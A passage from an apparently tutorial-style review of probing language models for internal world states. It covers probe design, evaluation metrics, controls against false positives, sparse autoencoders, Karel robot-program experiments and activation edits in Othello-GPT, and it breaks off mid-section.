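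Choosing a layer is usually easier, because researchers can train a probe on each one and compare the probes on the validation histories. Gurnee and Tegmark found that scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. The choice can make almost no difference among the last layers of a small model. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, probed OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer trained only on lists of Othello moves. Probes on its last three layers identified the contents of the board's squares with accuracies of 99.40%, 99.48% and 99.43%.

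### How to describe the state

A probe can fail because its labels describe the state differently from how the model represents it. In Othello, linear probes read the board far better when the labels are "mine" and "yours" rather than "black" and "white", as Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023).

Something similar happens in English. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each implying a trait such as bravery or patience, and read the activations at the full stops at layer 45 of 64. The activations at a single full stop encoded both the current character's trait and the previous character's, but in different directions, with almost uncorrelated probe weights (0.11). A probe trained to find "brave" for the current character would have missed it for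 the previous one. Their probe combines four linear classifiers and learns which to apply to each character at each token. It found more information than the model seemed to use. When asked whether anyone in the story was tall, the model relied on the copy stored with the character's own description, although the next character's tokens also contained the trait.

Researchers must also decide whether to decode the state as one variable or several. With three objects that each have five possible values, a single probe would need 125 classes, one for each state, and could not predict a state missing from its training data. Three probes with five classes each need only 15 rows of weights in total and can decode unseen combinations. Other probes decode propositions, such as "the key is in the chest", which suits English better than a fixed list of variables.

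Separate probes cannot show whether the facts share a common format, however. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built one probe for the whole Othello board. It learns a vector $r_s$ for each square and a vector $f_c$ for each possible content (mine, yours or empty), and scores each pairing as

$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B f_c,$$

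where $B$ is a matrix computed linearly from the activations. This probe has 56,582 weights, while separate linear probes for the 64 squares have 98,304, and both are about 99% accurate. The 192 directions that the separate probes find are therefore not 192 unrelated facts about the network.

### Why the metrics diverge

Per-fact accuracy is the share of individual facts that a probe gets right. Entity exact match is the share of entities for which the probe gets every fact right, such as both the colour and the amount of liquid in a beaker. State exact match is the share of moments at which the probe gets every fact about every entity right.

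Per-fact accuracy and state exact match can be far apart. If a probe decodes each of seven facts with 95% accuracy and its errors are independent, it gets all seven right only $0.95^7 \approx 70\%$ of the time. State exact match would be 95% if all the errors fell on the same states, and 65% if no state had more than one error.

In Li, Nye and Andreas's Alchemy experiments, a probe on T5 got 75.5% of beakers right but only 14.3% of complete states. Independent errors across seven beakers would give almost the same result, since $0.755^7$ is 14.0%. With BART, the probe got 75.0% of beakers right but only 7.6% of complete states, about half of what independent errors would give. This is probably because the probe often failed on beakers whose contents had changed, and nearly every state included some of those. Using the starting state as the prediction got no complete states right.

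It also helps to compute separate scores for steps where a fact changes and steps where it stays the same. A decoder that repeats the true previous state gets every unchanged fact right and every changed one wrong. A decoder that predicts a change after every sentence can catch the real changes but gets unchanged facts wrong. Liu reports both scores, along with how many changes the decoder predicts per 100 steps.

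Accuracy is also misleading when one label is much more common than the rest, as with objects that are almost never in a given box. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2022) therefore also estimates mutual information, the amount by which the activations reduce uncertainty about the label. Mutual information is at least the entropy of the labels minus the probe's average loss on new data. The book's five locations are equally likely in the long run, so their entropy is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits. If a probe's average loss is 0.5 bits, the mutual information is at least 1.82 bits, or 78% of the entropy.

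Stańczak and colleagues also ask which individual activations carry information about a property. Choosing the best 50 of 768 activations one at a time would normally require training more than 37,000 probes, so they train a single probe that works on any subset of the activations.

### A worked case: finding objects in bAbI stories

Liu's study shows how much a probe's design can affect the result. It uses two bAbI tasks whose stories average about 22 and 74 sentences. Liu runs Qwen2.5-7B on each story and saves its layer-14 vector at the full stop of every sentence. The goal is to recover the locations of all three objects after each sentence.

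A direct decoder learns from labels for the objects' locations. A composed decoder never sees those labels. It learns where each person is and who, if anyone, holds each object, and then applies a fixed rule: a held object is wherever its holder is, and any other object stays where it was. These are the main results:

| Approach | Decoder | Locations correct | Whole stories correct |
|---|---|---|---|
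| Direct | Linear probe | 42.0% | 0.0% |
| Direct | Two-layer probe with event-dependent transitions | 51.5% | 1.7% |
| Direct | Recurrent network reading the whole story | 58.1% | 1.0% |
| Direct | Transformer with event-dependent transitions | 77.5% | 24.2% |
| Composed | Two-layer probe | 46.2% | 0.1% |
| Composed | Two-layer probe with fixed transitions | 67.4% | 3.5% |
| Composed | Two-layer probe with event-dependent transitions | 98.1% | 82.8% |
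| Composed | Recurrent network reading the whole story | 99.6% | 92.3% |

The decoders with transitions are conditional random fields. An ordinary probe chooses the best state for each sentence separately, but a conditional random field chooses the best sequence of states for the whole story. It gives a sequence $y$ the score

$$S(y) = u_1(y_1) + \pi(y_1) + \sum_{t=2}^{T} \big[u_t(y_t) + A(y_{t-1}, y_t) + B_t(y_{t-1}, y_t)\big].$$

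The term $\pi$ scores the starting state, and $u_t$ scores how well each state fits the activations at sentence $t$. The matrix $A$ scores moves from one state to another. It is the same for every sentence, so it can represent a general tendency for the state to stay the same. The term $B_t$ also scores moves, but the decoder computes it from the activations at sentence $t$. The Viterbi algorithm then efficiently finds the sequence of states with the highest total score.

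An example with invented numbers shows why $B_t$ matters. Take the story "Mary went to the garden. John picked up the milk. Mary went to the kitchen." Suppose the first sentence gives 3 points to Mary being in the garden, the last gives 3 points to the kitchen, and the middle one gives nothing to either. Staying in the same room always earns 1 point. The correct sequence (garden, garden, kitchen) then scores 7, but so does the wrong one (garden, kitchen, kitchen). With fixed transition scores, the decoder can tell that Mary moved but not when. If it can also tell that the middle sentence is not about Mary moving, it can add 2 points for staying in the same room at that step, so the correct sequence scores 9 and the wrong one still scores 7.

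Event-dependent transitions raised accuracy from 50.9% to 98.7% for people's locations and from 74.6% to 99.4% for holders. The decoder was right about people's locations 99.6% of the time when they moved and 98.5% when they didn't, so it was not predicting that everyone stayed still.

The errors are also concentrated in relatively few stories. A story of average length has about 140 object locations to decode. If errors were independent, 98.1% accuracy would leave only about 7% of such stories entirely correct, but 82.8% of all stories were. One reason may be that the composition rule carries a mistake about an object forward until something else happens to that object.

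The 98.1% score has the benefit of hindsight, because the Viterbi algorithm can use later sentences to revise its reading of earlier ones. Liu therefore also tested a version that uses only the text so far. It keeps probabilities instead of committing to one sequence. If $q_t(\ell)$ is the probability that an object is in room $\ell$ after sentence $t$, then

$$q_t(\ell) = P(\text{nobody holds it})\,q_{t-1}(\ell) + \sum_p P(p\text{ holds it})\,P(p\text{ is in }\ell).$$

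This version still reached 97.3%, so hindsight explains very little of the result.

The decoder probably did nearly all of the tracking itself, because it scored just as well (98.5%) on word embeddings that had not passed through any of the model's layers. The size of the language model also hardly mattered, as the decoder scored 98.0% with Qwen2.5-0.5B. Both results make sense if the decoder only needs to know what each sentence says and works out the consequences itself. The high score shows that frozen activations can be good input for a tracking system, but it is almost no evidence that the language model tracks objects.

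Probes that read one sentence's vector at a time, with neither transitions nor the composition rule, come closer to measuring the language model itself, because they cannot carry information from one sentence to the next. They score only 50.9% for people's locations and 42.0% for the direct linear probe on objects. Even these scores don't show that Qwen has failed to keep track, because it might store Mary's location at the last mention of Mary and look it up only when a question requires it.

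Liu's direct and composed decoders also differ in their labels, their number of weights and their access to the rule, so the jump from 51.5% to 98.1% has no single cause. The composed decoder is still useful for reconstructing a story rather than studying a model. It reached 81.5% with 280 training stories, a tenth of the full set.

### Sparse autoencoders

All of these probes need labels, so they can find only the facts that researchers thought to label. A sparse autoencoder works without labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector $x$ from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

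$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d.$$

The columns of $W_d$ are the dictionary directions, and the numbers in $f$, called features, say how much of each direction to use. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active features, for example

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f\rVert_1.$$

Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a knight on a certain square. A controlled domain is very useful for finding out what each feature corresponds to, because researchers can compare the features with known facts.

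Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, made this comparison with models trained on chess and Othello moves. For their first measure, coverage, they found the feature that best matched each fact and scored the match with F1, which combines how often the fact is true when the feature is active with how often the feature is active when the fact is true. For their second measure, they rebuilt the whole board using only features that were right at least 95% of the time when active.

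For Othello, the best sparse autoencoders scored 0.52 on coverage and 0.95 on reconstruction, while linear probes scored 0.99 on both. For chess, the autoencoders scored 0.48 and 0.85, and the probes 0.98 on both. The autoencoders' gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that they often split a fact across several features, each covering only some of its cases. Scores also depend heavily on the type of autoencoder. Cao and colleagues compared eight types with similar numbers of active features on OthelloGPT and found reconstruction scores from 0.464 to 0.938.

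When the simulator provides labels, a linear probe is better than a sparse autoencoder for reading a known state. A sparse autoencoder is more useful when researchers don't know how the model divides up its domain, or suspect that they have labelled the wrong facts. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to look for features in OthelloGPT that track stability, meaning whether a disc can still be flipped later in the game. They found such features in layers 2 to 4, but the pattern varied when they retrained the autoencoder from a different random start. They acknowledge that the features may respond to simpler properties that correlate with stability, such as a disc being on an edge or in a corner.

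## Controls that separate what the model represents from what the probe learns

A probe may score highly because it reads a state that the language model represents, or because it has learned to work out the state itself from activations that record only the words so far. The second explanation is plausible because the probe, unlike the language model, is trained on the correct states. For example, if the activations record "put the key into box 1, move the key from box 1 to box 3", a flexible probe can learn to answer "box 3" even if the model doesn't represent the key's location.

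Researchers separate what the model represents from what the probe learns by using controls, which show how well a probe would score if the model did not represent the state. The easier controls catch only crude mistakes, and most of them cannot rule out that the model stores only a record of the words.

### Guesses, raw input and untrained models

The simplest control predicts the most common label without using the activations, or predicts that nothing has changed since the last event. The best prediction can also depend on the position in the text, so *Refit the Probe* (2026) accounts for position. Its control scores 50.0% on whether a count is odd or even, 24.2% on nested brackets and 17.7% on tracking the order of three items.

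A stronger control trains the same probe on the raw input. Li and colleagues build this comparison into their definition of a learned world model, and Barenholtz applies it with static word vectors. Researchers studying emotions in language models tried to exclude word cues by having stories written that never named the character's emotion. On stories produced from the same instructions, static vectors still separated each of twelve emotions from the rest, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. (AUC is the probability that a random story with the emotion scores higher than a random story without it, so chance is 0.5.) Both probes should get the same number of values per example, because extra values alone raise the score. Barenholtz therefore also compares the two after reducing each to 300 dimensions.

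A linear probe on raw input can be too weak a baseline, though. Suppose each sentence of a story says that Tom either presses a lamp's switch or waits. The lamp's state depends on whether the number of presses is odd or even, and in a long story no weighted sum of the separate events predicts the state much better than chance. A probe on the model's activations could do better just because the network combines its inputs nonlinearly.

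One control is to probe an untrained copy of the network with random weights. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain that such a network can do well because a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of an input, given enough random nonlinear features of it. In their simulation, two hidden numbers passed through a fixed random function and then a small network. With about 100 features, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly, whether or not the network had been trained.

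They also suggest running the regression backwards, to measure how much of the variation in the activations the state explains. With 1,024 features, the two numbers explained 99% of the variation in a network trained with a penalty on large weights and about 20% in the untrained network. This check is useful, but a low backward score would not prove that a language model lacks the state. The model's activations also encode grammar, vocabulary and much else, so the state could explain little of their variation and still matter.

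Probes can score well on untrained networks for text too. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) probed ELMo, a 2018 recurrent language model, for each word's part of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 96.6% on ELMo's two trained layers, and 96.3% on an untrained network that took ELMo's word vectors as input. On the harder task of finding the word that each word grammatically depends on, probes scored 89.7% and 84.5% on the trained layers, and 79.9% on the untrained network.

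If a probe does better on the trained network than on an untrained one, training has made the property easier to read. But training might make a world state easier to read just by producing a clearer record of the words, so this control doesn't rule out the second explanation.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's own method tests how much a probe can memorise. They give every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and keep it the same wherever the word appears. They then train the same kind of probe on these labels. No rule connects the words to the labels, so the probe has to memorise them one by one. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

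$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. It was just 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real parts of speech, and it could have reached that score largely by memorising words. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on real parts of speech by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to prevent overfitting, did not reliably raise selectivity.

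Networks with similar probe accuracy can also differ in selectivity. ELMo's second layer was barely more accurate than the untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

For world states, random labels should be assigned according to whatever shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation vector from a model's written reasoning will produce a correct answer when copied into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control gives all vectors at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same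 position. All 50 probes at the main layers outperformed the shuffled control, by an average AUC margin of about 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model.

*Refit the Probe* shuffles labels between whole sequences, so each text gets another text's states. Control probes fit to these labels scored within 0.3 percentage points of guessing. The real probes scored nearly 100%, except for one on a transformer tracking three items, which scored 93.8%.

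Low selectivity is hard to interpret because success on random labels depends on the model as well as the probe. A probe can look up a word's random label only if the activations identify the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for this success. It tests a method that probes a model through a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on randomly assigned parts of speech, which would make it the least selective probe in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although other tests suggested the opposite.

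### Description length

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of effort. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures that effort in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. The better a probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits she needs. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the message also has to include the information he needs to reconstruct it.

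In the online version, Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both of them train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode the next block, retrain it on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_i(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}),$$

where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels, $y$ are the labels and $h$ the activations. Take 800 labels for the book's location, sent in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. The first block costs 232 bits. If the probe then needs 1, 0.5 and 0.2 bits per label in the later blocks, the total is 512 bits. A slower probe that needs 2.2, 1.8 and 1 bits per label brings the total to 1,212, even if it ends up equally accurate once it has trained on all 800.

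Voita and Titov also use a variational code, which directly counts the bits Alice needs to send the probe's weights. On ELMo's first layer, this method pruned the probe's last two hidden layers to 55 and 35 units when the labels were real parts of speech, but only to 272 and 260 when the labels were random.

Description length correctly distinguished real labels from random ones in a case where accuracy did not. On ELMo's context-independent word vectors, a probe scored 93.7% on real parts of speech and 96.3% on random ones, so its selectivity was negative. The online code took 173,000 bits for the real labels and 302,000 for the random ones. Description length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. In another part-of-speech experiment, accuracy was 97.8% for a trained layer and 95.7% for an untrained one, while the code took 192,000 bits for the trained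 layer and 294,000 for the untrained one.

A probe that has to compute the state from a record of the words should need more data or more weights than one that reads the state directly, so its code should be longer. But nobody knows in advance how long either code should be, so the code length means little without a suitable comparison.

### Why random labels miss a record of the words

Comparing a probe's accuracy on true states with its accuracy on random labels does not show whether the model represents the state or the probe computes it. Suppose the activations contain only a list of past events. A probe can still learn the true states, because the same few update rules produce all of them. No rule produces the random states, so the probe cannot learn them this way. It would therefore score high on the real task and low on the control, as it would if the model represented the state. Shuffling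 states between texts has the same problem.

Jin and Rinard use the term *syntactic record* hypothesis for the idea that the activations contain only the inputs and the words. To test it, they change what the words mean, which gives them labels that are wrong for the original language but just as easy to compute from the words.

### Robot programs with hidden intermediate states

Their domain, the robot grid world described earlier, uses Karel, a teaching language developed at Stanford in the 1970s. Each grid is 8 by 8 squares and contains obstacles and markers. The robot has five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. The programs have no loops or conditionals, so every command leads to exactly one new state.

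Each of the 500,000 training texts contains five starting grids, the five grids that result from running a random program on them, and then the program itself, which is 6 to 10 commands long. The texts never show the intermediate grids. Jin and Rinard trained a 350-million-parameter transformer from scratch on these texts, using only next-token prediction. They tested it by having it write programs for new sets of five starting and final grid pairs. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs were correct for all five pairs.

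As the model wrote each program, Jin and Rinard ran the commands written so far to get the robot's true state. They averaged the model's activations over its layers, which gave 1,024 numbers per command, and trained probes to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to where it started and whether it faced an obstacle. The score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies. Probes for the current state, meaning the state after the command the model is about to write, scored 63.2 when linear, 79.1 with one hidden layer and 82.3 with two.

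These scores rose along with the model's ability to write correct programs. For the first half of training, only about 10% of its programs were correct, and the model often repeated itself. At one point it answered every request with nine commands to pick up a marker. Its programs then became more varied, and in the last quarter of training the share that were correct rose from 25% to over 90%. Over the second half of training, the share of correct programs and the linear probe's score were strongly correlated ($R^2 = 0.904$).

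The model may have recalled some states instead of computing them. Training texts show final grids only after six or more commands, and the linear probe's accuracy on direction jumped from 51.5% after five commands to 59.9% after six. But recall cannot explain why the probes were also fairly accurate on the states after one to five commands.

Evidence that the model plans ahead is weaker. The probe with two hidden layers scored 79.2 when predicting the state one command ahead and 77.3 when predicting two commands ahead. A baseline that repeats the true current state scored 83.9 and 75.6. Jin and Rinard stress that the baseline's score falls faster than the probe's. The baseline also starts from the exact current state, which the probe has to infer, so the probe's lower score one command ahead does not prove that the model has no plan. But the probe leads by only 1.7 points two commands ahead.

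### Changing what the commands mean

Jin and Rinard's control, which they call a semantic probing intervention, has four steps:

1. Keep the programs and the model's activations exactly as they are.
2. Give the commands new meanings.
3. Run every program again from the same starting grids under the new meanings, and record the new states.
4. Train a new probe to predict the new states from the old activations, and compare its score with the original probe's.

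They tried two sets of new meanings:

| Command | True meaning | Left and right swapped | All reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| move | move forward | move forward | turn left |
| turnLeft | turn left | turn right | turn right |
| turnRight | turn right | turn left | move forward |
| putMarker | put down a marker | put down a marker | turn left |
| pickMarker | pick up a marker | pick up a marker | turn right |

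If the activations contain only a record of the commands, a probe should be able to learn any of these meanings about equally well. If they contain the true state, the new probe has to work back from the wrong information and should do worse. These are the scores for the current state:

| Probe | True meanings | Left and right swapped | All reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
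| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The swap should hurt the probe only slightly if the model represents the true state, because the new state is nearly a mirror image of it. Suppose the robot starts facing north and runs turnRight, move, move, turnLeft, move. It ends up two squares east and one north. With left and right swapped, it ends up two squares west and one north. As long as no obstacle gets in the way, a probe that can read the true position only has to reflect it. How to reflect it depends on which way the robot started out facing, and a linear probe can't easily combine that with the position. That may be why the linear probe lost 5.9 points and the probe with one hidden layer lost just over 2.

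Reassigning every command should reduce accuracy more, because the true state no longer determines the state under the new meanings. The programs "turnRight, turnLeft" and "putMarker, pickMarker" both leave the grid as it was. Under the new meanings, the first makes the robot move forward and turn right, while the second makes it turn left and then right, so it ends where it began. A probe given only the true state could not tell these cases apart. For the probe with one hidden layer, accuracy fell by 12.4 points.

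The scores are therefore in the order one would expect if the model represents the true state. The control also worked on the earliest part of training, when the model wrote so few different programs that a probe could easily learn their states. Scores were misleadingly high then, but equally high with left and right swapped, so the difference was close to zero.

The sizes of the gaps are less convincing. The large gap comes from a slightly unfair comparison. Under the true meanings, two of the five commands turn the robot and two affect only markers. Under the reassigned meanings, four of the five turn it, so the robot's direction is harder to track even from a perfect record of the commands. Jin and Rinard later pointed out this flaw themselves. For the probe with two hidden layers, the gap for the current state was also not significantly related to the model's progress in training ($p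 = 0.169$).

Swapping left and right is a fairer test than reassigning all commands, since a mirrored world is exactly as hard to follow as the original. But the gap between the probe's scores for the true and swapped meanings is small and may have another cause. The text includes the final grids, which result from the true meanings. If the model's activations record those grids, a probe could get hints about the true state from them, and the hints would be less useful for the swapped state. Jin and Rinard also ran the model on the original programs with empty grids in place of the final ones. For the state before the upcoming command, the probe with one hidden layer then scored 79.8 with the true meanings, 79.5 with left and right swapped, and 64.7 with all commands reassigned. The model had never seen such input, so the smaller gap does not show that it fails to track the robot. But without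 the final grids, the left-right comparison provides little evidence that it does.

Together, the results count against the claim that the activations contain only a neutral record of the text. They do not show how much of the 79.1 comes from the model and how much from the probe, or whether the model uses the state to choose its commands. To test that last point, researchers need to edit the activations.

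The same idea can be used to test a model's behaviour. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) gives language models a program and formal rules for what its symbols mean, then changes the rules but not the program. A model that follows the rules should change its answer instead of keeping the one based on the symbols' usual meanings.

### Latent causal probing

A follow-up paper, *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024), works out when a comparison of this kind is valid. It starts from a structural causal model, a diagram of which variables affect which others. In its introductory example, the weather affects whether people take an umbrella to work, partly through the forecast. To find out how much of the effect goes through the forecast, one would compare the normal situation with one in which the forecast is always "sun", whatever the weather.

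In the robot texts, the starting grid and the commands determine a chain of states. The text shows only the first and last states. The ones between are latent, meaning they help produce the text without appearing in it. Inferring them could still help a model predict the commands. For example, if the robot is one square short of its final position and already facing it, the last command is probably "move".

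The true update rule $U$ affects a probe's score in three ways: through the text that the language model trains on, through the labels that the probe trains on, and through the labels in the probe's test. Only the first has anything to do with what the language model learned. Let $a(U_1, U_2)$ be the probe's accuracy when the language model trains on text produced by rule $U_1$ and the probe trains and is tested on rule $U_2$. The contribution of the language model's training, compared with some other rule $U'$, is

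$$a(U, U) - a(U', U).$$

To measure this directly, researchers would have to train a second language model in a world with different rules, which is very expensive for a large model. Jin and Rinard show that they can avoid this if $U'$ is a *valid baseline*, which requires

$$a(U', U') \ge a(U, U) \quad\text{and}\quad a(U, U') \ge a(U', U).$$

In words, the other rule must be at least as easy to probe as the true one, both when the language model was trained on the rule being probed and when it was trained on the other one. Researchers then only need to train a second probe. Suppose it does worse than the first, so that $a(U, U) > a(U, U')$. The second condition then gives $a(U, U) > a(U', U)$, so the language model's training must have contributed to the first probe's accuracy. The first condition gives the same result with the two rules exchanged. Both conditions involve a model trained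 on $U'$, so in practice researchers have to argue for them from the design of the domain.

The method also requires researchers to work out what the text would have been under the other rule. In the robot domain, they must change the final grids along with the hidden states, which removes the hints described above.

Jin and Rinard also distinguish states that the training texts determine from states that they leave open. For example, if the only training text began with "put down a marker", a rule that made the robot jump somewhere else and return on the next command could explain the same final grid. Researchers can train a probe on the determined states and test it on the open ones. If it succeeds, the model's representation carries over to situations that the training texts left open. Jin and Rinard report that the model represented the latent states and that its representations extended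 to new sequences of commands.

A valid baseline prevents false positives but can still miss a real representation. Swapping left and right meets both conditions by symmetry, provided that mirrored grids are equally common, but in the follow-up it produced only noise around zero, perhaps because a probe can easily compute the mirrored state from the true one. A good alternative rule should be as easy to follow from the words as the true rule, but the states it produces should be impossible to work out from the true states. In the robot domain, one could keep the marker commands unchanged and reassign only the other three, as in the table above. If programs used all five commands equally often, the robot would then move and turn as often as before.

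For the book, the cup and the key, the alternative rule could be that an object is in the first box a MOVE sentence names, not the second. After "Move the key from box 1 to box 3", the true answer is box 3 and the alternative answer is box 1. A record of the sentence would make both easy to find, although the second box has the advantage of being closer to the full stop where the probe reads. A record of only the key's current location would not reveal where it came from. If the probe scored clearly lower on the alternative rule, that would therefore be evidence that the model represents the state. Equal scores would not rule this out, since a model can keep both the state and the recent words.

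The table below matches each way of getting a misleading score to the control that catches it.

| False positive | Control that catches it |
|---|---|
| One label is very common, or facts seldom change | Majority and no-change guesses |
| The words already give away the answer | The same probe on raw input or static word vectors |
| The network's structure makes the answer readable without training | The same probe on a randomly initialised network |
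| The probe memorises labels for words or positions | Control tasks and selectivity |
| The probe is accurate only after a great deal of training or with many weights | Description length, compared with a baseline |
| The probe computes the state from a record of the words | New meanings for the same words |
| The new meanings are simply harder to learn | The conditions for a valid baseline |

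## A full test in a synthetic language: Othello games

The robot experiments did not show whether the model used the state that the probes found. Experiments on the board game Othello answer that question for one small model. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of moves and read the board from its activations. They then edited the activations to change a disc and checked whether the model's next moves suited the altered board. Kenneth Li's parable of the crow and the birdseed is based on this experiment.

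### From the rules to a trained model

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Four discs fill the centre at the start, and black moves first. A player must put a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The enclosed discs then change colour. A player with no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move.

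Suppose the white discs start on D5 and E4, and the black ones on D4 and E5. If black opens with C5, the white disc on D5 is now between black discs on C5 and E5, so it turns black. White can reply at C4, C6 or E6. The text of the game so far is "C5", with no mention of D5, colours or flipping.

The language has 60 words, one for each square outside the centre. Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves and used them to train a model usually called Othello-GPT. It has eight layers, 512 numbers in each activation vector and about 25 million weights. Its vectors for the 60 words started out random, so at first it had no information about which squares were neighbours. Because the moves are random, the best possible prediction gives each legal move the same probability. Which moves are legal depends on the board, so training rewards tracking the board, as it does in the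 box example when every event is valid.

On new games, the model's most probable move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another model without any game that opened with C5, which removed a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. This rules out recall of whole games, but the model could still have recalled familiar arrangements of discs, because different move orders can lead to the same board.

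Counting only the most probable move is also a lenient test. When Cao and colleagues had the model generate 1,000 complete games by sampling each move from its probabilities, 115 games contained an illegal move, a rate of roughly 0.2% per move. The training data matters too. A model that Li and colleagues trained on a much smaller set, about 140,000 games between human players, chose an illegal move 5.17% of the time.

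### Reading the board with the right labels

Li and colleagues first trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would give an error rate of 47%. The error of linear probes never fell below 20.4%, and they reached 26.7% even on an untrained network. Two-layer probes got the error down to 1.7% on the trained network but no lower than 25.4% on the untrained one, so the extra layer alone was not enough to work out the board from the untrained network's random scrambling of the moves. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that the probe, rather than the model, might still have computed the board.

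The linear probes had failed because of their labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75.0% with black and white labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reported almost the same gap. With the new labels, its probes' accuracy rose from 90.8% after the first layer to 99.5% after the sixth.

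The labels matter for the same reason as in the earlier example of the book and the key. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is about to move, or "yours" and white is about to move. If the activations encode ownership and turn in separate directions, a probe must combine the two to read the colour, which a two-layer probe can do but a linear one cannot.

The new labels also suit the model's task. Once the discs are "mine" and "yours", the rule for a legal move is the same for both players, so the model can use the same calculations on every turn. Consistent with this, Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier moves, attend only to the moves of the player whose turn it is, while others attend only to the opponent's.

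A poor linear score may therefore mean only that the researchers' labels differ from the way the model represents the state. Researchers can also try the description that would make prediction simplest. However, the more labels they try, the more likely they are to find one that works by chance, so they should confirm it on new games and with an intervention. They cannot work out which discs are "mine" from whether the move number is odd or even, because a pass leaves no token in the text and the same player then moves twice in a row. Cao and colleagues replay every game to find out whose turn it is.

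### Changing a disc in the activations

An intervention on the board has five steps:

1. Run the model on a partial game and take the activation vector $x$ at the last move, after some chosen layer.
2. Choose a square and its new contents. This gives an altered board $B'$, for which the rules determine the legal moves.
3. Change $x$ until the probe reads $B'$ from it.
4. Run the next layer on the changed vector, edit the result in the same way, and continue to the last layer.
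5. Compare the model's predictions with the legal moves on $B'$.

Li and colleagues carried out step 3 with gradient descent:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probe's prediction, $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy between that prediction and the altered board, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The intervention uses the same loss as probe training but adjusts the activations instead of the probe's weights.

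If a game opens with C5 and D5 is then changed from black back to white, white's legal moves change from C4, C6 and E6 to B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. No real game can reach this altered board, because black's first move always flips a disc. A model that relied on similar games from its training data would therefore have none to use.

Editing one layer is usually not enough. The edit changes only the vector at the last move, and later layers can still use the vectors at earlier moves, which contain information about the original board. In one case Li and colleagues show, a flipped disc went back to its old colour in the next layer, but the change lasted when they repeated the edit in later layers. The starting layer also matters, because early layers don't yet represent the board reliably, while an edit near the end leaves too little computation to turn the new board into new moves. The best results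 came from starting at layer 4 and editing five layers.

Researchers score the result by taking the model's $N$ most probable moves, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the altered board. They count the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves that are missing. In the example, $N$ is 5. If the model's top five moves were B5, C4, C6, D3 and E6, the score would be 2 errors, because C6 is illegal and the legal move F5 is missing.

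Li and colleagues tested 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. After the edit, the model's predictions averaged 0.12 errors on the reachable boards and 0.06 on the unreachable ones. Without the edit, they averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors when scored against the altered boards. Errors come in pairs because each illegal move in the list replaces a legal one, so an average of 0.12 means that at least 94% of the edits on reachable boards produced exactly the right set of moves.

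Nanda and colleagues replaced the gradient descent with a single addition at each layer:

$$x' \leftarrow x + \alpha v.$$

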